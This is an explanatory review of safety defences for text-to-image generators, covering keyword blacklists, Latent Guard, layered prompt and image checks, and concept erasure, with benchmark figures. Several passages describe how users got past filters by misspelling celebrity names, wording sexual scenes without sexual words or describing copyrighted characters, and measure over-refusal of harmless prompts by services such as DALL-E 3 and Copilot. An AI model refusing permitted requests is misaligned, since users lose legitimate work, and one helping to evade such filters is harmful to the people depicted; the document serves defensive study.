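# Keyword blacklists, retraining and token-level purification as defences for generative AI

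## How a prompt becomes an image, and where a defence can act

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Researchers have tested most of the defences discussed here on Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator trained on more than two billion captioned images from the web. Some of those images were sexual or violent, and the trained model can produce more like them. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 4,703 real users' prompts, chosen because they seemed likely to produce inappropriate images. Automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the resulting images as inappropriate.

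Developers have three main ways to prevent this. A keyword blacklist refuses any prompt that contains a banned word. Concept erasure retrains or edits the generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Token-level purification leaves the generator unchanged. It finds the harmful words in a prompt and alters only their internal representation while the generator runs. These defences act at different points between prompt and image, which largely determines what each can catch.

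### From prompt to image

A user might give the prompt "a wading crane beside a pond" to a latent diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder (CLIP, in Stable Diffusion's case) then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Inside the encoder, a mechanism called self-attention mixes information between tokens. "Crane" on its own could mean a bird or a machine, but in "a wading crane" its embedding takes in information from "wading", which points to the bird. Harmful meaning spreads in the same way. Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *DTVI* that a defence which alters only the offending token may therefore leave traces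 of its meaning in the others.

The picture itself begins as random noise. To save computation, latent diffusion works on a compressed grid of numbers, the latent, instead of on pixels. If compression shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64. A denoising network takes the current latent and estimates the noise in it, and the program removes a little of that noise and repeats. Most generators take around 50 such steps, because estimating all the noise at once is too hard. The network acquires this skill in training, where developers add known noise $\epsilon$ to the latents of real images and adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error

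$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $y$ is the caption and $\tau$ is the text encoder.

The words reach the picture through cross-attention, which occurs in several layers of the denoising network:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Each position in the latent supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each token supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The better a query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value flows into that position. The number of entries in each query, $d$, is used only to keep the scores in a sensible range. A patch where the bird's neck is forming might draw mostly on "crane", and a patch lower down mostly on "pond". The network computes $K$ and $V$ by multiplying the token embeddings by two fixed weight matrices, which are a common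 target for editing.

To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, generators use a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed. At every step the network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt's embedding $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The program combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing).$$

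The same formula, rearranged, is easier to interpret:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + (1+w)\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. Guidance amplifies this difference, from no amplification at $w=0$ to seven and a half times at $w=6.5$. One network can make both estimates, with and without the prompt, because its developers blank out the caption at random during training. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that guidance ties samples more closely to the prompt but makes them less diverse.

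After the last step, a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass, and the crane appears.

Newer generators have different components but work in much the same way. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer as its denoising network, while earlier versions used a convolutional network. Z-Image uses flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *OPSD-Erase* that both families still generate images by repeatedly applying a learned update to a latent that began as noise.

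### Five places for a defence

A defence can act first on the text of the prompt. Midjourney, a commercial image service, blocks prompts that contain certain words, according to *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024). Other services run a classifier over the prompt. Refusing a prompt at this stage takes little computation because the generator never starts.

A defender can also change the model's weights before any prompt arrives. Most concept erasure methods retrain part of the denoising network, usually its attention layers, though at least one retrains the text encoder. Closed-form editing solves an equation for new cross-attention matrices without retraining.

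Token-level purification acts on the embeddings, after the text encoder and before cross-attention. The two main examples are SAFREE and PurifyGen. In *SAFREE*, Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) justify working at this stage by noting that even a prompt that is gibberish to a human reader must pass through the same encoder as any other. Latent Guard also examines embeddings, but it refuses the whole prompt, so it is a filter placed one stage later rather than a purifier.

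A defence can also steer the denoising steps. The simplest way is to replace the empty prompt in the guidance formula with a "negative prompt" that describes unwanted content. Exaggerating the difference between the two noise estimates then pushes the image away from that content. Safe Latent Diffusion instead adds a third noise estimate, for a text that lists unwanted content, and corrects only the parts of the latent where the prompt's estimate is moving towards that content. Its milder settings skip the first few steps to preserve the composition. Its strongest setting cut the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 9%, and Schramowski and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining 9% were false positives from the classifier. SAFREE and DTVI each change the embeddings and also intervene during denoising.

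The last point where a defence can act is the finished image. Stable Diffusion ships with a checker that withholds images it classifies as unsafe, though the model must generate them first. According to *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), companies deploy this kind of checker and prompt classifiers more often than other defences.

*DSS* (2026) groups prompt filters and image checkers with all other defences that leave the weights unchanged, while Tan and colleagues treat filters and checkers as a separate class. In practice, the most important distinction is whether a defence changes the weights. When a model runs on a company's servers, a user cannot switch off any of the five defences. Once the weights are public, as Zheng and colleagues stress, anyone can run the model without its filters, purifier, steering or checker, so only a change to the weights can still act as a defence. This already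 happens. Schramowski and colleagues found that a public site running Stable Diffusion would produce images that the built-in checker withholds. Even edited weights offer no protection against someone willing to retrain the model, a case that Zheng and colleagues exclude from their claims.

### Four senses of "unseen"

Defences are easy to build for prompts that their designers have anticipated. For example, an operator who wants no pictures of cranes can put "crane" on a blacklist. Unseen prompts are harder to defend against, and the literature uses "unseen" for at least four different situations.

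- **New wording for a listed concept.** The prompt describes a tall grey wading bird with a red crown.
- **A concept nobody listed.** The prompt asks for a heron, which the operator would also have banned but forgot.
- **A deliberately adversarial prompt.** Someone has written it, or had software search for it, because it gets a crane past the defence.
- **A different generator.** The prompt may be perfectly ordinary, but the operator has moved the defence to a model it was not built for.

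*PurifyGen* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports "strong generalization to unseen prompts, concepts, and model architectures". Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

The Latent Guard experiments give the clearest evidence that a defence can do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. Liu and colleagues built test sets that were half safe and half unsafe, so guessing would score 50%. A blacklist classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones contained a listed word, but only 54.9% when a synonym replaced the word and 58.7% when adversarial text did. A language model asked to judge the same prompts improved from 74.7% with the listed word to 86.7% with the adversarial text, so passing a harder test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one.

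Latent Guard can take on new concepts without retraining, but somebody still has to add them to its list. It scored 86.7% on 145 concepts that were absent from its training, but the experimenters had put those concepts on the list before the test, so the score doesn't show how well it handles unlisted ones. Its accuracy with a shortened list is a better guide. On an outside collection of prompts, accuracy fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with half of it and 54.8% with a tenth.

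A paraphrase of a listed concept tends to have an embedding close to that of the original, so a defence that measures closeness has a fair chance of catching it. An unlisted concept has no such reference point unless it resembles something on the list. Adversarial prompts differ from both because attackers select them, discarding those that fail and keeping those that work, so a defence can do well on typical prompts and still fail on these. For the same reason, a fixed set of adversarial prompts written against older systems is an easier test than an attacker who can try prompts on the new one.

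Moving to another generator can break a defence even if the prompts stay the same. A weight edit is specific to the weights it was computed for, and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild several earlier methods to run them on Z-Image. One of the rebuilt edits, meant to turn cats into dogs, left a cat in 14% of images when prompts resembled its training examples and in 52% when the wording changed (half of the reworded prompts were in Chinese). Purification is easier to transfer because a program can recompute the embeddings of the listed concepts with the new encoder, but it may be less effective on the new model. On one adversarial set, Yoon and colleagues found that SAFREE cut harmful results from 83.1% to 11.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 64.6% to 43.0% on Stable Diffusion 3.

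### Measures and test sets

Two measures describe safety. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts that still yield harmful output, so lower is safer. The defence success rate (DSR) compares the defended model with the undefended one:

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{N_b - N_d}{N_b} \times 100\%,$$

where $N_b$ is the number of harmful images without the defence and $N_d$ the number with it. Higher is safer. If the defence makes matters worse the figure is negative, and that does happen: Tan and colleagues measured −12.33% for one concept-erasure method on sexual prompts from real users.

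ASR and DSR can give very different impressions of the same result. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest had an ASR of 74.2% on the adversarial set P4D and 11.5% on the real-user set I2P. Most of that gap came from the prompts, since the undefended model had scored 98.7% and 17.8%. The corresponding DSRs, which measure the reduction relative to the undefended model, are about 25% and 35%.

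Safety figures mean little without a check on quality, since a generator that produced only grey fog would have an ASR of zero. Zheng and colleagues came close to seeing this. One edit of Z-Image brought unsafe images down to 1.3%, but the model's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures show what the prompt asked for, collapsed from 61 to 14. Three other quality measures recur in this literature:

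- **FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far apart two collections of images are, using statistics of features that a standard image-recognition network extracts. Lower means more alike.
- **CLIP score** measures how well an image matches its prompt, by comparing their CLIP embeddings. Higher is better.
- **TIFA** also measures faithfulness to the prompt, but through questions: a model answers questions about what the picture should contain, and the score is the share it gets right.

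Most of the evidence comes from six sets of prompts.

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 prompts by real users, covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity |
| P4D | Adversarial prompts for sexual content |
| Ring-A-Bell | Adversarial prompts for nudity (the part Yoon and colleagues use) and for violence (the part Tan and colleagues use) |
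| MMA-Diffusion | Adversarial prompts for sexual content |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Adversarial prompts for sexual content, from research on generators that had already undergone concept erasure |
| COCO | Harmless captions of everyday photographs, for measuring quality |

Some papers call the first five sets "adversarial" without distinction, which is misleading for I2P. I2P mostly tests whether a defence catches harm that is not evident from a prompt's wording. Its prompts come from a public gallery of users' images, which was searched with 26 keywords and phrases for the seven kinds of content. I2P contains the prompts behind the top results. The search matched keywords to images, not to the wording of prompts, and a toxicity classifier flagged only 1.5% of the prompts.

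Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the test set has the same name. For undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yoon and colleagues report an ASR of 17.8% on I2P and 95.7% on MMA-Diffusion, while Zheng and colleagues report 34.7% and 79.0%. The second paper's figure is higher on I2P but lower on MMA-Diffusion, so no simple correction will reconcile the two. Quality scores also vary. The same model has a TIFA of 0.803 in Yoon and colleagues' paper and 0.317 in Cao and colleagues'. FID depends on the choice of comparison images, and Yoon and colleagues use the undefended model's output, which other papers do not always do. A comparison between two defences is safest when both scores come from the same experiment.

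## Filters that refuse a prompt for its words or its meaning

The simplest defence, a keyword blacklist, checks the text of the prompt before the text encoder processes it. A program first normalises the prompt by converting capitals to lower case, collapsing repeated spaces and often stripping accents and punctuation, so that "CRANE" and "crane" become the same string. It then searches the result for each entry on the list. If it finds one, the service refuses the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.

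A filter that uses substring matching refuses a prompt if a listed word appears anywhere in it, even inside a longer word. If an operator lists "crane" to block pictures of the bird, the filter refuses "two cranes in the mist" but also "a boy craned his neck". Matching only whole words would allow the prompt about the boy, but it would also allow "cranes" unless the operator lists the plural. Under either rule, the filter refuses "a crane on a building site" and accepts "a tall grey wading bird with a red crown", because it compares letters, which are only a rough guide to what the picture will show.

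The great advantage of a blacklist is that it takes little computation and no training. Searching a short prompt for thousands of phrases takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, and new phrases can be added without retraining a model. That matters at the scale of current services. OpenAI counts more than 3 billion images a week across its image products, according to The Next Web. Liu and colleagues timed a language model of seven billion parameters, used as a prompt filter, at 0.383 seconds per prompt. If every one of those images had its own prompt, checking them one at a time would keep about 1,900 processors busy around the clock. A filter that wrongly refused 1% of 3 billion prompts would turn away 30 million a week.

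Word lists remain common. *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) calls them industry-standard, and Liu and colleagues name Midjourney and Leonardo.ai as services that appear to use them. But companies seldom explain their filters in detail, so much of what outsiders know comes from incidents.

### Designer, Copilot and Sora 2

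In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. The technology news site 404 Media, in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* (2024), traced them to 4chan and a Telegram channel, where people made such images with Microsoft's free image generator, Designer. VentureBeat noted that Designer and DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it, already had blocks on explicit imagery. Users had got round these by misspelling celebrities' names and describing sexual scenes without sexual words. Microsoft strengthened its filters soon afterwards, and 404 Media reported that these methods no longer worked. Neil Turkewitz, a former recording-industry executive, objected that protection for celebrities may do nothing for less famous people. A list of names has the same limit, since it covers only the people someone thought to include.

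Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, spent months testing the image generator in Copilot and wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about the images it produced. Its images about abortion rights, for instance, had included demons and monsters. By 8 March 2024 Microsoft had blocked the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (a reference to cannabis), according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator after employee goes to FTC* (2024). Even the misspelling "pro choce" triggered a refusal, IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*.

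Microsoft blocked the terms "pro choice" and "pro life", the ordinary names of the two sides in the American abortion debate, because of the harmful images the model drew in response. When Windows Central asked Copilot for a picture of a pro-choice person, the refusal included the line "Sometimes even safe content can be blocked by mistake." The block also did nothing about problems not tied to a particular phrase, such as violent car-crash scenes, which The Decoder noted were still possible.

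OpenAI went through both kinds of failure within weeks. After it released its video generator Sora 2 in late September 2025, users immediately filled the app with famous cartoon characters. OpenAI had at first allowed characters unless their copyright holders opted out. It soon switched to requiring owners to opt in, and tightened the filters. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* (2025) described an app that refused requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, both in the public domain, and for Dracula hanging out in Paris.

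The tighter filters still let a lot through. In tests for 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* (2025), Sora 2 refused prompts that named a video game, a cartoon series or a well-known streamer. When prompts described them or garbled their names instead, it produced close copies of the game and the cartoon and a fair likeness of the streamer. The article compares this with the weakness of keyword filters, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the moderation worked. It argues that a real fix would require removing the copyrighted material and retraining the model, at enormous expense.

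OpenAI's system card for Sora 2, which sets out the model's safeguards and safety tests, describes something more elaborate than a word list. It lists text and image classifiers that check prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) also mentions checks on both prompts and outputs. These accounts are compatible with what 404 Media found, because a trained classifier can come to depend on a name that appeared in most of its training examples, and from outside it would then look much like a blacklist. The tests also show that the checks on finished frames missed recognisable characters, so the prompt filter was not the only safeguard that failed. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.

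### How often services refuse harmless prompts

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the first large test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, for image generators. They started mostly from harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn them into image prompts in nine categories, such as privacy, self-harm and violence. Gemini then removed the prompts it judged harmful. When people checked samples of the remaining prompts, more than 92% in every category were harmless. The researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals than the test suggests. The final set contains 4,600 harmless prompts, and a companion set contains 1,785 harmful ones.

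| Service tested by Cheng and colleagues | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3 through the programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |

These models are now old, but the two rows for DALL-E 3 are still useful because they compare the same generator through ChatGPT and through the programming interface. It refused almost three times as many harmless prompts through ChatGPT, which suggests that the filters around the model caused the difference. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT applied a stricter policy. Across the systems tested, safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898.

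Sensitivity to particular words seems to be part of the cause. In the category of illegal activities, DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT refused 74% of harmless prompts and 67% of their harmful counterparts. It refused a prompt for a scene in a video game about smuggling but accepted one that showed smuggling as real. When Cheng and colleagues had Gemini reword the harmless prompts, refusals fell to 3%. But human raters judged that only 44% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from wording alone. Wording also can't explain every case, because FLUX1.1 Pro refused more harmless than harmful prompts in the same category, and its filter is applied to the finished image, according to Cheng and colleagues.

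OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) measures the trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals in GPT-4o image generation, using prompts from outside testers. With only prompt and image filters, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, those figures rose to 97.1% and 14.4%.

### Matching meanings: Latent Guard

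Latent Guard still uses a blacklist, but it compares prompts with the list by meaning instead of spelling. To do this, Liu and colleagues added a small trained layer to the generator's own text encoder.

Suppose "murder" is on the list and the prompt is "a man gets murdered". The encoder turns both into token embeddings. The added layer then applies cross-attention, which the generator also uses to condition the image on the prompt, but here the listed concept supplies the queries and the prompt supplies the keys and values. The attention weights should be high for "murdered" and low for "a", "man" and "gets", so the output mostly reflects the part of the prompt that relates to murder. The layer runs sixteen copies of this mechanism in parallel, and a linear layer merges their outputs into a single prompt embedding $h_p$. Because the queries come from the concept, the same prompt gets a different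 $h_p$ for every entry on the list. A separate linear layer turns the concept into an embedding $h_c$.

Training has to place $h_c$ near the embeddings of prompts that contain the concept and far from all others. Liu and colleagues use a contrastive loss. With one matching prompt per concept, its standard form is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(h_c,\,h_u)/T}}{e^{s(h_c,\,h_u)/T} + \sum_{n} e^{s(h_c,\,h_n)/T}},$$

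where $s$ measures similarity, $h_u$ is the embedding of an unsafe prompt about the concept, the $h_n$ are the embeddings of prompts that should end up far away, and $T$ is a constant. The loss is small when the matching prompt is much more similar to the concept than the rest are. The prompts to push away include unsafe ones about other concepts, and also a safe rewrite of the matching prompt, such as "a man gets kissed". Since the two versions share everything except the murder, the layer can separate them only by picking out the murder.

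The filter needed these safe prompts to work well. Liu and colleagues measured its performance with the AUC, the probability that a filter ranks a random unsafe prompt as more dangerous than a random safe one (0.5 is guessing). When they trained it without any safe prompts, the AUC on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. Replacing the cross-attention with a simpler layer lowered the AUC less, and mostly on adversarial text, where it fell from 0.908 to 0.818.

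In use, the filter computes the cosine distance between $h_c$ and $h_p$ for every concept on the list. This distance depends only on the angle between the two embeddings, and is zero when they point the same way. The filter refuses the prompt if

$$1 - \cos(h_c, h_p) < \gamma$$

for at least one concept, where $\gamma$ is a threshold that the operator sets. A higher threshold catches more harmful prompts and refuses more harmless ones.

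To add a concept, the operator runs it through the trained layers once and stores the resulting $h_c$. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new US president's name after an election. Adding a concept requires no retraining, but a different text encoder needs its own trained layer. The layer has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in the CLIP text encoder, and trains in about half an hour on one graphics card. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts adds roughly a millisecond to the text encoding that the generator already performs.

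### Detection scores on CoPro

No public dataset paired harmful prompts with the concepts in them, so Liu and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to write one. CoPro ("Concepts and Prompts") has 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. Mixtral wrote short unsafe captions around each concept and then rewrote them as safe ones. The team trained Latent Guard on 578 of the concepts, using only captions that named them outright, and kept the other 145 for testing. Every list-based filter had those 145 concepts on its list.

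| Accuracy on 145 held-out concepts | Concept named | Synonym | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| CLIPScore (closeness of plain CLIP embeddings) | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| BERTScore (the same idea with another text encoder) | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Language model with no list | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Half the prompts in each column are safe and half are unsafe, so accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe prompts that the filter refuses and the share of safe prompts that it accepts. A filter that accepts every prompt, or refuses every prompt, scores 50%. The blacklist scored slightly lower on synonyms, at 48.2%, so it refused a larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones.

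The table can also be used to estimate how often the blacklist blocks innocent text. Mixtral was told to include each concept word exactly. If it always did, the blacklist caught every unsafe prompt in the first column, and its average of 89.5% implies that it wrongly refused 21% of the safe prompts. On the longer list of 578 training concepts, where the blacklist scored 80.5%, the same reasoning gives a false refusal rate of 39%. Those rates are high for prompts that Mixtral had rewritten to be inoffensive. They are consistent with substring matching, since every new entry is another string that may appear inside an ordinary word.

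Latent Guard is slightly less accurate than the blacklist when a prompt names the concept, but loses only about five points when the wording changes. Its scores on the training concepts (86.8%, 82.8% and 82.9%) are within about a point of those on the held-out ones, so the layer seems to have learned a general way of matching concepts to prompts, not just the 578 it was trained on. Accuracy was similar, between 80% and 87%, on prompts from three other attack methods. However, all of these attacks exploit CLIP embeddings, which Latent Guard also works on. When Liu and colleagues retrained it for the OpenCLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy on the held-out concepts was somewhat lower, at 84.0%, 77.0% and 78.4%.

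The language model in the table is WizardLM-7B, which classified each prompt as safe or unsafe. It beat Latent Guard on adversarial text but did worse in the other two columns, and it took several hundred times as long to run. It is small by today's standards, so the comparison doesn't show how Latent Guard would compare with the language models that now screen prompts for commercial services.

### Outside datasets and shorter lists

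Because machine-written captions may differ from what users type, Liu and colleagues also ran the same filters on two outside datasets, with the 578 training concepts as the list. Unsafe Diffusion is an existing collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and I2P++ combines the real-user prompts of I2P with harmless COCO captions. Latent Guard classified 79.4% of Unsafe Diffusion and 70.1% of I2P++ correctly, compared with 75.2% and 65.0% for the language model, and 47.2% and 48.5% for the blacklist. Latent Guard's scores are probably a little high, because Liu and colleagues chose the best distance threshold for each dataset separately, which an operator can't do for prompts that have yet to arrive.

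The same architecture, trained as an ordinary classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe without any list, scored 73.7% and 65.4% on the two datasets, about five points below Latent Guard each time. Checking for specific concepts appears to carry over better to unfamiliar prompts than learning a general notion of "unsafe", at least with this training data.

That advantage depends on having a good list. When the experimenters removed nine tenths of the entries, accuracy fell close to chance on Unsafe Diffusion and from 70.1% to 56.1% on I2P++. On CoPro, it fell from 86.7% to 62.0% for prompts that named a held-out concept, but only from 86.8% to 81.0% for prompts that named a training concept. Latent Guard may be better at connecting the concepts it was trained on with related ones. The number of remaining concepts may also matter, since a tenth of the training list is still about 58 concepts,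 while a tenth of the held-out list is about 15.

### Later tests and newer filters

A retest by other researchers in October 2026 produced much less favourable results. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) set each filter's threshold so that it refused 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, and counted how many unsafe prompts it caught. Averaged over nudity and violence, Latent Guard caught 40% to 43%, depending on the generator, while an ordinary text classifier caught 25%. GuardT2I, a newer filter that translates a prompt's embeddings back into plain language to reveal a disguised meaning, caught 40% to 42%.

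These figures are more consistent with the roughly 80% from CoPro than they seem. A filter can reach 80% accuracy by catching 85% of unsafe prompts while wrongly refusing 25% of safe ones, and few services would accept that many false alarms. Results also depend on the prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Latent Guard caught 52% to 56% of prompts from four adversarial sets for nudity, but only about 20% of the sexual prompts in I2P, whose wording often contains little sign of sexual content.

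Li and colleagues propose checking the prompt after generation has started. Guidance already compares the network's activity with and without the prompt, and their detector reads that difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A simple linear classifier decides whether to stop. The detector caught 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts at the same 5% rate of false alarms. However, it needs separate training for each generator and each kind of harm, and it loses much of the speed of a prompt filter. Stopping at step 15 saves 61% to 72% of the generation time, so a refused prompt still takes roughly a third as long as a finished picture.

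In the same experiments, the filters raised many more false alarms on 1,600 of the harmless but suspicious-looking OVERT prompts than on ordinary text. The text classifier refused 38% of these prompts, GuardT2I 26% to 33%, Latent Guard 14% to 16% and the new detector 5% to 8%. Li and colleagues had adapted the trainable filters on 200 similar prompts, which probably helped them. Even so, Latent Guard raised about half as many false alarms as GuardT2I while catching a similar share of unsafe prompts.

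Other recent work tries to avoid refusals. Lee and colleagues have a language model propose small rewrites of a risky prompt until one seems safe, and then check the resulting image. *InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, grades each prompt by its embeddings, refuses only the worst and adjusts the embeddings of borderline ones. In Alibaba's tests on five generators, it was at least as safe as a conventional prompt classifier paired with an image classifier, and disturbed harmless prompts 57.5% to 73.5% less.

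### How current services combine filters

Liu and colleagues recommend using Latent Guard alongside other defences. They would start with a word blacklist, which takes little compute and catches the obvious cases, then use Latent Guard for rephrased prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion during generation, and a checker on the finished image. They also warn that anyone with Latent Guard's released weights can search for prompts that get past it, so an operator should train a private version.

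Large services combine several filters. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI runs safety classifiers on the request before generation begins. A model trained to reason about content policy then checks everything that goes into the generator and the resulting picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much each stage contributes, which companies rarely disclose. Prompts designed to break the rules produced 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged 685 of them to be violations.

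| Share of violating images caught | Standard mode (685 images) | Thinking mode (464 images) |
|---|---|---|
| By the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| By the check on the image | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| By at least one of the two | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| By the prompt check alone | 8.8% | 10.6% |

The image check caught more than the prompt check in both modes, but each caught violations the other missed. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of violating images and the image check missed 12.7%. If these failures were independent, both checks would miss 2.9% of the violating images. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the failures overlap somewhat more than chance would produce. The prompt check still caught 60 of the 87 violating images that the image check missed, which is the main argument for layering filters.

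In thinking mode, the model reasons about a request before drawing and often turns a forbidden request into a permitted one. In this mode, 6.7% of images broke the rules, against 22.0% in standard mode, but the remaining violations were harder to catch, especially by checking the prompt. About 99% of outputs in both modes were either harmless or blocked. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless requests the same filters refused, so the figures cover only one side of the trade-off that Cheng and colleagues measured.

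By September 2026, language models had also taken over the first check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes "LLM-based policy checks" on requests before the generator starts, and a reasoning model that again monitors inputs and outputs. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts, the two versions of Images 2.5 showed the user an unsafe image in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The differences are not statistically significant.

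Results varied more between kinds of content. With the better-performing version, sexual prompts led to a visible unsafe image in 0.52% of cases, and the filters blocked 89.1% of these prompts. Prompts about crime and other wrongdoing had the highest rate of visible unsafe images, 2.86%, and the filters blocked only 10.2% of them. Most of the rest produced images that OpenAI's grader rated safe.

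## Retraining and editing the generator

Unlike the filters described so far, changes to the weights are meant to remove the ability itself from the model. The methods range from training a new model on cleaner data, which takes more than a hundred thousand GPU-hours, to recalculating about 2% of the weights in a second.

### Filtering the data and training again

The most drastic approach is to remove explicit images from the training data and retrain the model, as the developers of Stable Diffusion did for version 2.0. This took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). On the I2P prompts, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and still found them in 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of slightly less than half. Users also complained that picture quality had suffered.

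A data filter works on training images, so it doesn't depend on how users word their prompts. But it removes only what its classifier recognises, and the side effects are hard to predict. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad et al., 2023) cites earlier findings that removing one kind of undesired content can expose another, and that removing toxic material can introduce new biases. Each retraining attempt takes 150,000 GPU-hours, so developers can't work out by trial and error which images to leave out.

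### Fine-tuning with ESD

Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and trains them a little further. In ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the developer supplies only a few words that name the concept. The method needs no images, because the original model can already draw what it has to forget. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$. Each training step has three parts:

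1. The copy in training partly denoises a random latent, with the concept $c$ as its prompt. This gives a noisy latent $z_t$.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with $c$ and once with the empty prompt $\varnothing$.
3. The program combines these two estimates into a target and adjusts $\theta$ so that the new model's estimate for $c$ moves towards it.

The loss is the squared distance from that target:

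$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2.$$

The term in square brackets is the difference the prompt makes. Ordinary guidance amplifies this difference, whereas ESD subtracts it. If $\eta$ were 0, the model would learn to respond to the concept's name as it would to an empty prompt. At $\eta=1$, it learns to move away from the concept as far as it used to move towards it. Training for 1,000 steps builds this avoidance into the weights.

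The target follows from a statement about probabilities. ESD aims for a model in which

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}},$$

so an image $x$ becomes rarer the more strongly the original model associates it with $c$. Taking logarithms and gradients, and applying Bayes' rule to $P(c\,|\,x)$, gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x) = \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\,|\,c) - \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big].$$

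A diffusion model's noise estimate is proportional to such a gradient, so swapping each gradient for the matching noise estimate produces the target.

The choice of weights to train matters a great deal. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the words reach the picture, so the erasure depends largely on the words in the prompt. This suits artists' styles, which users normally request by name. In a study with 13 participants, Gandikota and colleagues asked how likely it was that a picture came from a given artist, on a scale from 1 to 5. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, and ESD-x brought this down to 1.12. (The artists' real works averaged only 3.85.)

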